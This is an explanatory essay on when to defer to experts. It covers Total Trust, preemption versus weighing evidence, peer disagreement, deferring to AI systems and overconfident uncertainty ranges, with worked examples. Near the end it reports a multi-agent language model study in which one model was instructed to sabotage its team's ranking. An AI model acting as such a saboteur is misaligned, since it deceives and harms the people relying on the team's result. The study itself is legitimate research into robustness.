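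The reverse holds only because the condition covers every reasonable measure of accuracy. Squared error alone isn't enough. In a case adapted from Dorst and colleagues, the expert is 90% sure of a flood half the time and 40% sure the other half. The newcomer thinks that a flood follows 80% of the time when the expert says 90%, and never when the expert says 40%. The newcomer's own credence is therefore 0.4. Its expected squared error is 0.24, compared with 0.165 for the expert's credence.

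The newcomer shouldn't let this expert make every decision. A bet that wins $15 if there is a flood and loses $85 if there isn't is worth accepting only if the chance of a flood is above 85%. The expert accepts it when their credence is 90%, but the newcomer thinks the real chance is then 80%. The newcomer should therefore expect to lose $2.50 on average by letting the expert decide whether to bet. A measure of accuracy that gave most of its weight to errors around 85% would favour the newcomer's credence over the expert's. Some philosophers hold that squared error is the only correct measure, and on their view expecting an expert to be more accurate isn't enough reason to trust them with every decision.

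Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a simpler proof that makes the link between accuracy and decisions easier to see. Molinari scores a person's opinions by adding up the losses on gambles those opinions would lead the person to wrongly accept and the missed gains on gambles they would lead the person to wrongly refuse. Different measures of this kind weight gambles differently, so one can safely leave any gamble to an expert who does better on every such measure.

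### A forecaster worth hearing before you decide

The post *Local Trust*, which explains the theory of Dorst and colleagues to a wider audience, describes a weather forecaster named Alice who always gives one of four forecasts of rain. The table shows what the newcomer believes about these forecasts.

| Alice's credence in rain | How often she has it | Chance of rain when she does | Contribution to the overall chance |
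|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% | 0.067 |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% | 0.233 |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% | 0.100 |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% | 0 |
| All forecasts | 1 | | 0.400 |

Before hearing from Alice, the newcomer has a credence of 0.40 in rain. When Alice says 75%, the newcomer moves only to 0.70, because Alice is slightly overconfident when she says that. Reflection would require moving to 0.75, so the newcomer is not following it, even though Alice may have no doubts about her own expertise.

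But the newcomer does satisfy Total Trust about rain. Alice is at least 75% sure of rain on 40% of days, and it rains on three quarters of those days (0.30 out of 0.40). So if the newcomer learns only that she is at least 75% sure, their credence becomes exactly 0.75. The days when she is certain and right are just common enough to offset her overconfidence on the other days in that group. If they were any rarer, the newcomer could no longer totally trust her. The newcomer meets the conditions for the other thresholds by a wider margin. When Alice is at most 25% sure, for example, the chance of rain is about 17% (0.10 out of 0.60).

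In the following bet, the newcomer would do better to let Alice decide than to decide alone, and better still to hear her forecast before deciding. Suppose the bet wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't, so it is worth accepting only if the chance of rain is above 72%. Deciding alone, with a credence of 40%, the newcomer refuses and gets nothing. Alice would accept at 75% or 100%, for an average gain of 0.30 × $28 − 0.10 × $72 = $1.20. A newcomer who hears her forecast first accepts only when she says 100%, because hearing 75% raises the newcomer's credence only to 70%. The average gain is then $28 × 1/15, or about $1.87.

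According to *Local Trust*, Alice never does worse than the newcomer acting alone, whatever the stakes, and sometimes does better. A newcomer who hears her forecast and corrects it does better than Alice only when the correction changes the decision, which here means on bets that break even between 70% and 75%. The correction also barely improves accuracy, reducing the expected squared error from about 0.1458 for Alice to 0.145 for the newcomer who has heard her, compared with 0.24 for the newcomer alone.

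The newcomer contributes knowledge of Alice, not of the weather. No fixed weighting of the two estimates would produce the final answer, since the newcomer's credence differs from Alice's when she says 75% but matches hers exactly when she says 25%. One reader of the post objected that the newcomer seems to be a better judge of Alice's forecasts than she is. The reply accepted this and gave a more extreme case. Someone whose own credence in rain is 50% might know that Alice will say either 60% or 40%, and that it always rains when she says 60% and never when she says 40%. They would rather bet on her credences than on their own, but would also consider her wildly underconfident.

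### Trusting someone about one subject

The newcomer totally trusts Alice only about rain. Deferring to an expert on a single question requires Total Trust only for quantities that the answer to that question settles. Most real deference is limited in this way. Dorst and colleagues note that people defer to their political opponents about what the opponents' favourite news network says, but not about whether it is true. They may also defer to their future selves about how busy next month will be, but not about how hard to work today.

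Limiting the subject also makes Total Trust weaker than Reflection even when the expert has no self-doubt. If the newcomer had to trust a fully self-assured expert about everything, including the expert's own forecasts, the two principles would coincide. Alice would fail that stronger requirement. If the same $28 bet on rain were cancelled unless she said exactly 75%, she would want it on those days, since she would expect to gain $3. The newcomer's credence in rain on those days is only 70%, so the newcomer would expect to lose $2 (0.70 × $28 − 0.30 × $72 = −$2). This bet depends on what Alice says as well as on the rain, so it falls outside the subject on which the newcomer trusts her. The newcomer can therefore be right to leave every simple bet on rain to Alice and still refuse to leave her this one.

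The link between Total Trust and accuracy holds for a single quantity, such as next week's rainfall, as well as for all quantities together. Dorst and colleagues also report that preferring to hand over every decision on a subject to an expert implies Total Trust in the expert on that subject, but they only conjecture the reverse.

### What the theory leaves out

Few people know as much about any expert as the newcomer knows about Alice. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, imagines someone who opens a weather app and is completely surprised to read that there is a 30% chance of a hurricane hitting London on Thursday. To respond by the standard rules of probability, this person would need to have had, beforehand, a credence in a London hurricane and a view about what it would mean if the app showed 30%, 31%, or any other number. They would need the same for every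 other expert and every other claim. But experts regularly talk about things that laypeople have never considered, and Roussos argues that even a rational person may have no prior opinion on them.

Roussos proposes that people should instead adopt the expert's credence and adjust their other credences to fit. This works even for a claim they have never seen before, though Roussos accepts that it can't settle what to do when experts disagree. Roussos also defends simply copying the expert's credence in ordinary cases. Real experts aren't perfectly calibrated, but a layperson who doesn't know which way they err can still expect to do better by copying them than by keeping their own earlier credence. In Alice's case, for example, copying her would add less than 0.001 to a newcomer's expected squared error.

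The theory also assumes that everyone has precise credences that obey the laws of probability. People often break those laws, for instance by giving 60% to a flood and 50% to no flood. It may also be wrong to expect precision from somebody who knows nothing about rivers. A range, say from 40% to 60%, might describe that person's credence better than the single number 50%.

Learning something can turn a precise credence into a range. *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences* (Molinari 2024) discusses a puzzle based on one by the philosopher Roger White, retold here with the river. A friend who knows whether there will be a flood takes a fair coin, writes the true answer on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, and paints over the markings so that nobody else can tell which side is which. The newcomer's credence in heads is exactly 0.5. The friend then tosses the coin, and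 it lands with "flood" showing. The newcomer can now infer that it landed heads if and only if there will be a flood, so their credence in heads spreads out to the same range as their credence in a flood. It would have spread out just as much if "no flood" had shown. The newcomer therefore knew before the toss that they would soon have good reason to be less definite about the coin, yet they had no reason to be less definite already.

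White took this as an argument against imprecise credences, because it seems to break the rule that people should defer to their better-informed future selves. Molinari answers that a person's opinion includes not only the range for one claim but also how that claim is connected to others. The newcomer can still defer to the future self by matching the whole opinion instead of only the range for heads. But this essay assumes that experts are never modest, and leaves open how to combine self-doubt with imprecision. The earlier *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari 2023) adapted Total Trust to imprecise credences, in a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, someone who learns that the expert would accept a gamble should find it acceptable too. The weak form requires only that they not want the other side of it.

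None of these refinements would help the newcomer find an expert. Roussos observes that defining an expert as someone whose credences one would adopt does not help much in identifying experts, and Total Trust has the same limitation. It concerns the accuracy that the newcomer expects, given what the newcomer already believes. A newcomer convinced that the fortune-teller's predictions nearly always came true could satisfy Total Trust towards the fortune-teller, let the fortune-teller decide about the furniture, and still have coherent credences even as the river flooded the house.

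## Whether your own reasons keep any weight

A newcomer who hears the weather service's forecast still has a hunch about the river and some reasons for it, however weak. Philosophers disagree about whether those reasons should still count. Some defend preemption, the view that the newcomer should stop using them once a recognised expert has answered. Others think the expert's word is very strong evidence to weigh with the rest. A similar dispute is about whether people may ever trust their own opinion more than that of someone just as able.

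### The case for setting your own reasons aside

The main argument for preemption is about success rates. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz devised it for authority in general, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. Suppose an authority is right more often than you are on a set of questions, and you have no other relevant information. If you give your own reasons any weight, they will sometimes lead you to reject the authority's answer. When they do, you will be wrong more often than the authority, so you do best by giving your own reasons no weight.

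Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions about a patient's health, the patient is right about 60%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 44% of the questions, and the doctor will be right on about 73% of those. A patient who always follows the doctor is right 80% of the time, compared with 75% for one who sides with their own opinion in a random quarter of the disagreements.

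The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a leading critic of preemption, replies that the patient could keep using their own reasons and still follow the doctor every time, by giving the doctor's opinion so much weight that it always wins. Thomas Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, objects that such a weight would be arbitrary. The natural weight is proportional to how trustworthy each person is, and it doesn't always let the authority win. In Grundmann's example, an authority has a credence of 0.55 in some claim and a layperson has 0.1. If the layperson considers the authority twice as trustworthy and weights the two credences to match, they get 2/3 × 0.55 + 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.4. The layperson then thinks the claim is probably false, although the authority, who is more reliable, thinks it is probably true.

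But the argument from success rates is about which answer to choose, and the patient also has to decide how confident to be. The doctor is right about 86% of the time when the two agree and 73% when they disagree. If the patient always adopts the doctor's answer, but with a credence of 0.86 after agreement and 0.73 after disagreement, their expected squared error is about 0.156. If they ignore their own opinion and stay at 0.8, it is 0.16. The improvement is tiny, but it still shows that the patient's opinion can be useful even when it should never change the answer.

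Grundmann has another argument, which would rule out even this small use of one's own opinion. It relies on what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, which makes other evidence unusable instead of outweighing it. Suppose you have proved a theorem and then learn from a trustworthy source that you have been breathing a gas that makes bad proofs look valid. Grundmann thinks you can no longer rely on your proof, even if it is perfect, although the news is not evidence against the theorem.

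An authority's opinion is supposed to make it irrational to use your own reasons. By Grundmann's definition, you have good reason to think that an authority reasons better than you about the subject and has very probably considered all your relevant evidence. Grundmann also assumes that a body of evidence normally supports only one rational conclusion, so if you depart from the authority's judgement, you are probably being irrational. Your own reasons will either lead you to the authority's conclusion, in which case they make no difference, or away from it, in which case you should distrust them.

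Grundmann illustrates this with Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic and works out in seconds that 175,998 plus 22,453 is 198,451. If you get a different total, you have almost certainly made a mistake. It is less clear that getting the same total makes no difference, because two people who add separately are unlikely to make the same slip, so you should be even more confident in the answer. Grundmann also acknowledges relying on the controversial assumption that evidence of having reasoned badly makes a belief irrational even if the reasoning was good.

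### When an expert says something absurd

Lackey defends the total evidence view, on which people should always weigh an expert's testimony together with their other evidence. In a standard example supporting this view, a doctor who has always given good advice tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. That is more than one pill a second, and the patient should obviously refuse. But if the doctor's word replaces all the patient's reasons, it is hard to see how the patient could recognise the advice as absurd.

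Lackey suggests following an authority unless one is certain that the authority is wrong or the claim is highly doubtful. Grundmann doubts that this would improve anyone's record, because true claims by experts often sound absurd to laypeople. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and lets the contestant switch to the last one. Switching wins two times in three, since it wins whenever the first pick was wrong, but about 85% of people don't switch because they think the odds are now even.

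Some people concluded that explosives must have brought down the World Trade Center, because the towers fell in 14 to 16 seconds and an object in free fall would have taken about nine. Experts' simulations showed that a collapse should take that long. Grundmann argues that people who test experts' claims against their own sense of what is plausible are more likely to accept conspiracy theories.

Both sides can find cases that support their view, and Grundmann accepts that whether Lackey's policy would work better is an empirical question. Laypeople can sometimes tell which kind of case they are in, though, because they know whether they have relevant experience, as nearly everybody has with taking pills but hardly anybody has with skyscrapers collapsing.

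Grundmann responds to the problem of absurd advice by limiting preemption to reasons about the subject itself. A patient may still take into account that the doctor is drunk, has taken bribes or contradicts every other doctor. The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg denied that a virus causes AIDS, and Grundmann blames his influence on the South African government for hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. Few laypeople could have refuted Duesberg on the biology, but they could have learned that his colleagues had considered and rejected his arguments.

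This answer fails when a whole profession is corrupt. Race theory dominated biology in Nazi Germany, so a layperson who went by what most experts thought would have accepted it. Grundmann concedes that preemption gives laypeople no safe way out of such a society's errors, but thinks they would rarely have recognised the official science as false by their own reasoning either. Even if that is true of the biology, people don't have to refute a biologist before refusing to help persecute their neighbours, because deferring to someone about a fact doesn't mean letting them make the moral decision.

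The philosopher Sofia Bokros tried to settle the dispute by asking only which policy makes a person's credences most accurate. Bokros argues that people who are certain of an expert's superiority on a question should normally adopt the expert's credence, but can also change their mind about the expert. A patient might be 99% sure that the doctor knows better about any given treatment, but 99.9999% sure that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour. If the doctor prescribes that dose, the patient should give up the less certain belief, that the doctor knows better. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) cites this work in support of the total evidence view.

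Bayes' rule supports this and shows how far trust can fall. Suppose the advice has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, and a doctor who was thinking clearly would give it only if it were correct. A badly confused doctor would give it one time in a hundred. A patient who was 99% sure the doctor was thinking clearly should be only about 1% sure after hearing the advice.

Grundmann would let the patient withdraw trust only for outside reasons, such as the doctor being drunk. Bokros also lets the patient use what they know about pills, which seems right, because confused doctors are far more likely than competent ones to say something absurd. The same reasoning supports trusting experts whose claims are merely surprising. Suppose a contestant gives the mathematicians' answer to the Monty Hall puzzle only a 5% chance of being true, and thinks half of incompetent mathematicians would give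 it anyway. If the contestant was 99% sure that a mathematician was competent, hearing the answer should lower that confidence only to about 91%, and the contestant should switch doors.

Since people are almost never completely certain that an expert is superior, Bokros recommends a weighted average:

new credence = q × expert's credence + (1 − q) × own credence,

where q is the probability that the expert is superior on this question. If q is 0.95, the expert's credence is 0.9 and the layperson's is 0.2, the new credence is 0.865. Bokros concludes that preemption is correct only when q is exactly 1 and that the total evidence view is correct the rest of the time. In practice, a layperson facing a real expert should still come close to copying them. The formula works only if q is the layperson's trust after hearing what the expert said. A patient who used the 99% from before the appointment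 would end up taking the pills.

The formula also doesn't apply when the layperson has evidence that the expert lacks. Bokros imagines an amateur detective who finds a clue that the police have missed. Ideally, the amateur should believe what the chief inspector would believe after learning about the clue. Amateurs are usually bad at predicting that, because they don't know how the clue fits with the rest of the evidence. It makes more sense to give the inspector the clue and then ask again.

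### Deferring to AI systems

Lange applies this dispute to AI systems that are more accurate than human experts at some task, such as reading medical scans. Lange thinks preemption is riskier with AI than with people, even though the argument from success rates seems to favour copying these systems. Users of a system that is usually right may assume its answer reflects everything relevant, including things only they know. The system doesn't hesitate or express doubt as a struggling human expert might, so users have fewer chances to notice something is wrong. Many systems also give no reasons, so a doctor who drops their own reasons in favour of the system's answer is left with none they understand.

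Lange therefore argues that people should treat a system's output as a contributory reason, which adds to their own reasons without replacing them. In practice, this means deferring by default but holding back in four cases:

- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI source disagrees.
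- The user has evidence of their own that the system has plausibly not considered.

Lange expects professionals to keep more of their skills this way, because they have to watch for these cases. The policy also gives accuracy as a reason for human oversight, whatever one thinks about accountability. In 2025, Lange thought few existing systems would easily qualify for default deference, though some medical imaging systems came close.

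This policy is closer to preemption than it sounds. Grundmann would stop deferring in much the same cases, because he requires authorities to be experts on the question and to have considered the layperson's evidence, and because he holds that rejection by their peers defeats their authority. Lange's users defer in all other cases, as Grundmann would.

The two also agree that people should keep practising their own judgement. Grundmann describes an amateur mathematician who accepts theorems on an expert's word but still tries to prove them, to understand why they are true and to see whether his skill is improving. A radiologist could do the same by reading each scan before looking at the system's answer.

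The exception for the user's own evidence is the easiest to abuse, because people readily convince themselves that they have information a system lacks. Nine in ten of the bail judges discussed earlier did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

### Deferring to equals

Preemption applies only to superiors. In *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), Gregory Lewis extends a similar idea to equals, arguing that your own opinion should count for no more than that of any other equally able person. Lewis thinks that on almost every question you should believe what an idealised consensus of experts would believe, even if you find a different view more convincing.

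Lewis starts with Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good judges of whether a certain tree is an oak. They have told each other all their reasons, but Adam's credence is still 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either of them and should settle on 0.6. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so Lewis argues that they should do the same. Adam may not understand why the shape of the leaves doesn't persuade Beatrice, but she is just as puzzled that it persuades him, and each is equally likely to be the one missing something.

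Lewis argues that Adam would count his own reasons twice if he moved back a little towards 0.8 because he knows them best. Those reasons already produced the 0.8 that went into the average. If Adam averages 0.6 with his original 0.8, he gets 0.7, the same result as giving his own opinion three times as much weight as Beatrice's.

But averaging is a rule of thumb, and it can fail badly when equals have different evidence. Lewis cites an example from the programmer Hal Finney in which two people each learn how a different one of two tossed coins landed, then state their credence that both landed heads. Both coins landed heads, so each person says 1/2. Each can now be certain of two heads, because the other would have said 0 if their coin had landed tails, but averaging their credences still gives 1/2.

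Lewis expects a more exact rule to give much the same results as averaging in ordinary cases. That is plausible for people who have shared all their evidence, but less so for people who haven't. Suppose Adam and Beatrice both started at 0.5 and reached 0.8 and 0.4 from independent evidence. Adam's evidence multiplied the odds of an oak by 4, and Beatrice's multiplied them by 2/3. Together they multiply the odds by 8/3, which gives a credence of about 0.73, while averaging gives 0.6. This is a problem for averaging but not for Lewis's main point, since Adam and Beatrice should both move to 0.73.

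The case for modesty gets stronger as more people give their opinions. If their guesses scatter independently around the truth, the typical error of the average is the typical error of one guess divided by the square root of the number of guesses. The average of 10 guesses is typically off by about a third as much as a single guess, and the average of 100 by a tenth. Real groups gain less, because people who rely on the same sources tend to make the same mistakes.

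### Who counts as an equal

Lewis's argument assumes that Adam and Beatrice already know they are equals. Critics object that a person's own reasoning about the disputed question should help decide whether they are equals. Suppose the newcomer considers two river forecasters equally good until one says the water will stay low because of the phase of the moon. The newcomer should trust that forecaster less, even though the only new evidence is a bad argument about the question the newcomer is trying to answer. The example of the doctor and the pills supports the same conclusion.

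But Adam could misuse this by deciding that anyone who isn't persuaded by those leaves must be bad at identifying trees, and then he would never have to give way to anyone. It helps to ask whether an outsider who had heard both arguments would also trust one person less. An outsider would trust the forecaster less for relying on the moon, but wouldn't trust Beatrice less for finding the leaves less convincing than Adam does.

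Lewis accepts that nobody can choose experts without using some judgement of their own. In a public debate in 2018, Lewis and Habryka discussed how much the answer depends on which experts one chooses. For example, most people believe in God, and so do theologians. Philosophers and people with higher IQs are less likely to believe, but most philosophers of religion do. Lewis admitted that this lets people pick experts who support the answer they want, which is the worry Yudkowsky raised about Beckstead's rule.

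Lewis's credence that God exists is about 0.1. Lewis gives little weight to the number of believers, because they don't form their beliefs independently, and discounts the views of philosophers of religion, because religious people may be more likely to enter the field. These adjustments are sensible, but they depend on Lewis's judgment, so the 0.1 is partly Lewis's own opinion.

As a compromise, Lewis suggests that people could use their own judgement to divide a question into parts, then defer on each part. Some astronomers once thought space travel was infeasible. They agreed with the early rocket scientists about how much acceleration it would take, but they weren't experts on whether a rocket could produce it. Somebody who treated space travel as a question for astronomers would have deferred to the wrong people.

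### When a whole profession may be wrong

In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky attacks modesty. He argues that bad incentives often stop institutions from adopting good ideas, even when the ideas are easy to find and very valuable, so outsiders can sometimes do better than the experts. The stock market is hard to beat because anyone who notices a wrong price can make money by correcting it. Nobody can correct a central bank's policy that way, and one of the book's examples is Yudkowsky's decision to trust the economist Scott Sumner over the Bank of Japan.

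In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of the book, Yudkowsky advises people to form a theory of where incentives make experts reliable and correct it from experience. He reports having both overestimated and underestimated American doctors. One reader, in *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, found the book's thesis fairly obvious and had never come across the extreme modesty it criticises, though Lewis's essay comes close to that position.

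Lewis answers people who think experts are biased by asking "How are you better?", much as Beckstead did about the mispriced derivatives. Political ideology may distort economics, but it affects amateur economists too. Drug companies care more about sales than truth, but a drug that works is easier to sell. Even someone who discredits an entire profession will usually find another group that knows more than they do, such as informed people outside universities. *Book review* (2017), a blog post about Yudkowsky's book, similarly advises people who think they can see how to fix an institution to have decent evidence that they are above average, because somebody would probably have already adopted a solution that was obvious to the average voter.

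Lewis thinks people are usually mistaken when they answer his question by saying they have noticed something the experts missed. Students in an introductory economics course learn a simple argument that a minimum wage makes employers fire their least productive workers, and some consider it decisive. Professional economists all know the argument, but a poll of 38 found them about evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would harm low-skilled workers' employment. People who do have new evidence should predict how the experts would react to it, as Bokros advises the detective to do, and then test the prediction by publishing the evidence.

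Lewis also considers people with a reputation for being right when the experts are wrong. Lewis's impression, not based on a systematic count, is that their unusual claims are right more often than chance would predict but still usually wrong. When one of them attacks a consensus, others should become less confident in it and perhaps look into the question, but they shouldn't switch sides.

Yudkowsky's point about incentives still holds despite these replies, but mainly as a reason to look for a better source. In the Bank of Japan case, he found one in another economist.

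Another objection is that modesty defeats itself. Someone who defers to experts about everything should also defer to the philosophers who study disagreement, and Lewis acknowledges that only a minority of them accept views like this one. Lewis suggests that some of the others may be defending people's right to keep their opinions, without claiming that doing so makes them more accurate. Lewis notes that many theories about uncertainty run into trouble when applied to themselves, and in the end proposes being modest about everything except modesty.

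That exception looks arbitrary, since Lewis wouldn't let economists make one for economics. But the objection doesn't show that modest people are less accurate about rivers or wages. A rule can improve someone's beliefs on nearly every subject even if it gives the wrong answer about itself.

### Averaging and deferring in teams of language models

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether groups of language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, make good use of their best member. Each model in a team of four first gave its own answer. The team then discussed the problem for four rounds, and a majority vote of the models' final answers decided the result.

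Some of the tasks came from research on human teams. In one, a team that has crash-landed on the Moon must rank 15 items by how useful they are for survival. A team's error is the total distance between its ranking and NASA's. The researchers made one model the expert by giving it the official reasoning about every item, and in some runs they told the other models who the expert was. The teams that didn't know had 79% more error than the expert working alone, and the teams that knew had 82% more. The figures were 56% and 59% on a similar task about a disaster at sea, and 99% and 74% on a task about choosing a student president. On each task, chance could easily produce the difference between the teams that knew and the teams that didn't.

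Pappu and colleagues then used another language model to classify what the team members said. In one conversation, the expert explained that a heater didn't belong higher on the list because the team was on the sunlit side of the Moon and its spacesuits controlled their own temperature. Another model praised the arguments on both sides and proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise.

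Teams tended to fall further behind their expert when non-experts suggested compromises more often (a correlation of 0.55 on the Moon task and 0.69 on the student president task), and less far behind when non-experts yielded to the expert more often (−0.44 and −0.68). The patterns on the sea task were similar but not statistically significant. In tests with teams of two, four and eight models, larger teams fell further behind.

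The researchers also gave teams, many with stronger models, 100 questions from each of five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. No model was best on every question, so for each question they told some teams which member had the most expertise.

| Test | Best single model | Team that didn't know the expert | Team that knew the expert | At least one model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
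| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The paper's headline result, that teams fell short by 6.3% to 41.1%, compares teams that didn't know who the expert was with the standard in the last column. A team could meet that standard only by recognising the right answer whenever any member had it. The same teams did much worse than the best single model on MATH-500, but at most one or two points worse on the other tests. Teams that knew the expert beat the best single model on four of the five tests, but the researchers had used the correct answers to identify the expert, which real teams can't do.

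The Moon task is good evidence that a group wastes an expert's knowledge by averaging it with the opinions of people who know much less, as the weighting formula for combining two estimates predicts. But the experiment can't show that deferring is better in general, because the researchers ensured the expert was reliable by supplying the official reasoning. The survival and election tasks also used only two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, and the correlations don't prove that compromising caused the errors.

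In another experiment, Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. The teams did only slightly worse than usual, and the researchers suspect that compromise diluted the saboteur's influence just as it had diluted the expert's. A team that deferred to whoever seemed most expert would lose this protection if it picked the saboteur.

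## How wide your uncertainty should be

A newcomer who adopts a forecaster's best guess should usually allow a wider margin of error than the forecaster does. The forecaster's margin usually describes how wrong they expect to be if their methods work, and the newcomer also has to allow for the chance that the methods don't work.

Experts' best guesses also tend to be more reliable than their margins of error. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer. Some questions were about the industry and others about the university, so each group served as the experts on one subject and the novices on the other. Experts' ranges had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower. These two effects cancelled out,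 leaving experts about as overconfident as novices. A newcomer can therefore have good reason to adopt an expert's estimate but not the expert's range.

### What a margin of error leaves out

Suppose a hydrologist expects the river to rise 30 inches over the next week, with a standard error of 5 inches. If her errors follow a bell curve, the rise has a 90% chance of being within about 8 inches of her estimate. The newcomer thinks she is probably right about her own accuracy, but sees a 20% chance that her real standard error is 20 inches, perhaps because her model has never dealt with so much ice. The newcomer's variance is then

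0.8 × 5² + 0.2 × 20² = 20 + 80 = 100,

which makes the standard deviation 10 inches, twice what the hydrologist admits. The 90% interval grows from about plus or minus 8 inches to about plus or minus 14.

The doubt widens the 50% interval only slightly, from plus or minus 3.4 inches to 4.1, because the hydrologist is probably as accurate as she thinks. But it triples the 99% interval, from plus or minus 13 inches to 39. Doubt about a source therefore matters most to people who worry about rare, extreme outcomes, such as a flood that would destroy the house.

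A newcomer with this doubt doesn't totally trust the hydrologist about the river. Total Trust would cover every quantity that depends on the rise, including the squared distance between the rise and 30 inches. The hydrologist expects this squared distance to be 25, while the newcomer expects 100.

With more than one source, disagreement adds to the uncertainty. If the newcomer thinks that one of several sources has the right approach but doesn't know which, the full variance is

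average variance the sources admit + average extra variance from doubting them + variance of their estimates.

For the hydrologist, the admitted variance is 25 and the doubt adds 0.2 × (400 − 25) = 75. Suppose a second hydrologist, with the same standard error and the same 20% doubt, expects a rise of 42 inches. If the newcomer thinks each is equally likely to have the right approach, the best estimate is 36 inches. Each forecast is 6 inches from that, which adds 6² = 36 to the variance. The total variance is 25 + 75 + 36 = 136, so the standard deviation is 11.7 inches.

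The calculation is different if the hydrologists have made independent measurements of the same thing. Averaging then cancels some of their errors, as it did with the hunch and the forecast, and the variance of the average is only 50 before the newcomer compares the two estimates. Their disagreement is still evidence about their accuracy. Two hydrologists with independent standard errors of 5 inches would differ by 20 inches or more only about one time in 200. A 20-inch gap would therefore raise the chance that at least one of them has the larger standard error from 36% to about 87%. A 12-inch gap would raise it only to 40%. Close agreement would be reassuring if they had worked separately, but not if they had used the same faulty gauge.

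### Scoring a range

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that their 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time. But a forecaster can easily be calibrated without telling anyone anything useful. Someone who gave a thousand-mile range for nine river levels and a hair's-breadth range for the tenth would be almost perfectly calibrated at 90%. A useful forecaster must also be sharp, which means giving narrow intervals.

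The interval score measures both. For an interval from l to u, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × the distance by which the truth falls outside the interval,

where α is the chance of a miss that the forecaster allows. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each inch by which the interval misses costs as much as 20 inches of extra width. The table applies the score to three intervals for the rise in the river. The last column is the average score the newcomer should expect, given a 20% chance that the hydrologist's standard error is really 20 inches.

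| 90% interval | Score if the river rises 33 inches | Score if it rises 50 inches | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 ± 8.2 | 16.4 | 252.4 | 56 |
| 30 ± 14.1 | 28.2 | 146.2 | 51 |
| 30 ± 40 | 80 | 80 | 81 |

The hydrologist's own interval scores best if the river behaves as expected and very badly if it doesn't. The widest interval covers the outcome in both cases, but it is so wide that the newcomer should expect it to score worst.

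Raising the top of an interval by an inch always adds 1 to the score, but it also subtracts 20 if the truth is above the new top. Raising it is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a rise that high is more than 1 in 20. The same goes for lowering the bottom, so the best interval is the middle one, which leaves a 5% chance on each side and is an honest 90% interval. A forecaster who expects this score gains nothing by sounding more or less sure than they are.

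### How often people's ranges contain the truth

Psychologists have tested people's uncertainty ranges since the 1960s and have usually found them too narrow. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, call this overprecision, meaning excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. They report that people's 90% intervals contain the right answer less than half the time.

In the classic experiment, reported in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1969), Alpert and Raiffa asked people about quantities such as total US egg production in 1965. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) reports that about 33% of the participants' 50% intervals contained the truth. Alpert and Raiffa then gave some people detailed feedback on typical overconfidence and begged them, "For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (the ends of the ranges).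 The hit rate rose to 43%, still short of 50%. In a passage quoted in the statistics blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), Alpert and Raiffa warn that telling people to spread out isn't enough, because questions and people vary so much.

That variation alone makes intervals miss more often. Suppose someone's 90% intervals have the right width on average, but half are half as wide as they should be and half are one and a half times as wide. If the errors follow a bell curve, the narrow ones contain the truth 59% of the time and the wide ones 99%, for an overall hit rate of 79%. Soll and Klayman's *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, an earlier paper with the same main title as McKenzie and colleagues', found that uneven widths can produce overconfidence. But the main cause was that people generally made their intervals too narrow,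 sometimes only 40% as wide as needed. At that width, a 90% interval would contain the truth about 49% of the time, close to the hit rates in other experiments.

People who know little about a subject give wider ranges, but they don't widen them enough. Block and Harper asked 100 psychology students for ranges they were 50% sure contained the true value. Half the students estimated things they had seen, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, and half estimated things they hadn't, such as the area of Singapore. For the unfamiliar quantities, the top of the typical range was 4 times the bottom, compared with 1.8 times for the familiar ones. Yet only 29% of the ranges for unfamiliar quantities contained the true value, compared with 49% for familiar ones. Among students warned about overconfidence, the figures were 38% and 54%.

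In *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues offer a likely explanation for why people's ranges are too narrow. In their experiments, people's ranges roughly matched how much the world varies but added nothing for their own ignorance of where the right answer lay. People knew they were ignorant but didn't know how to include that in their ranges. A newcomer who hears that a river's level usually varies by 5 inches a week could make the same mistake by treating those 5 inches as the whole uncertainty about a forecast that might be wrong for other reasons.

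Long experience doesn't prevent overconfidence. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia regularly asks professional economic forecasters how likely they think various ranges of growth and inflation are. *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (Irish Times, 2024) reports on a study of 16,559 forecasts from this survey. The forecasters were 53% confident on average but right 23% of the time, and when they were certain, they were wrong a third of the time.

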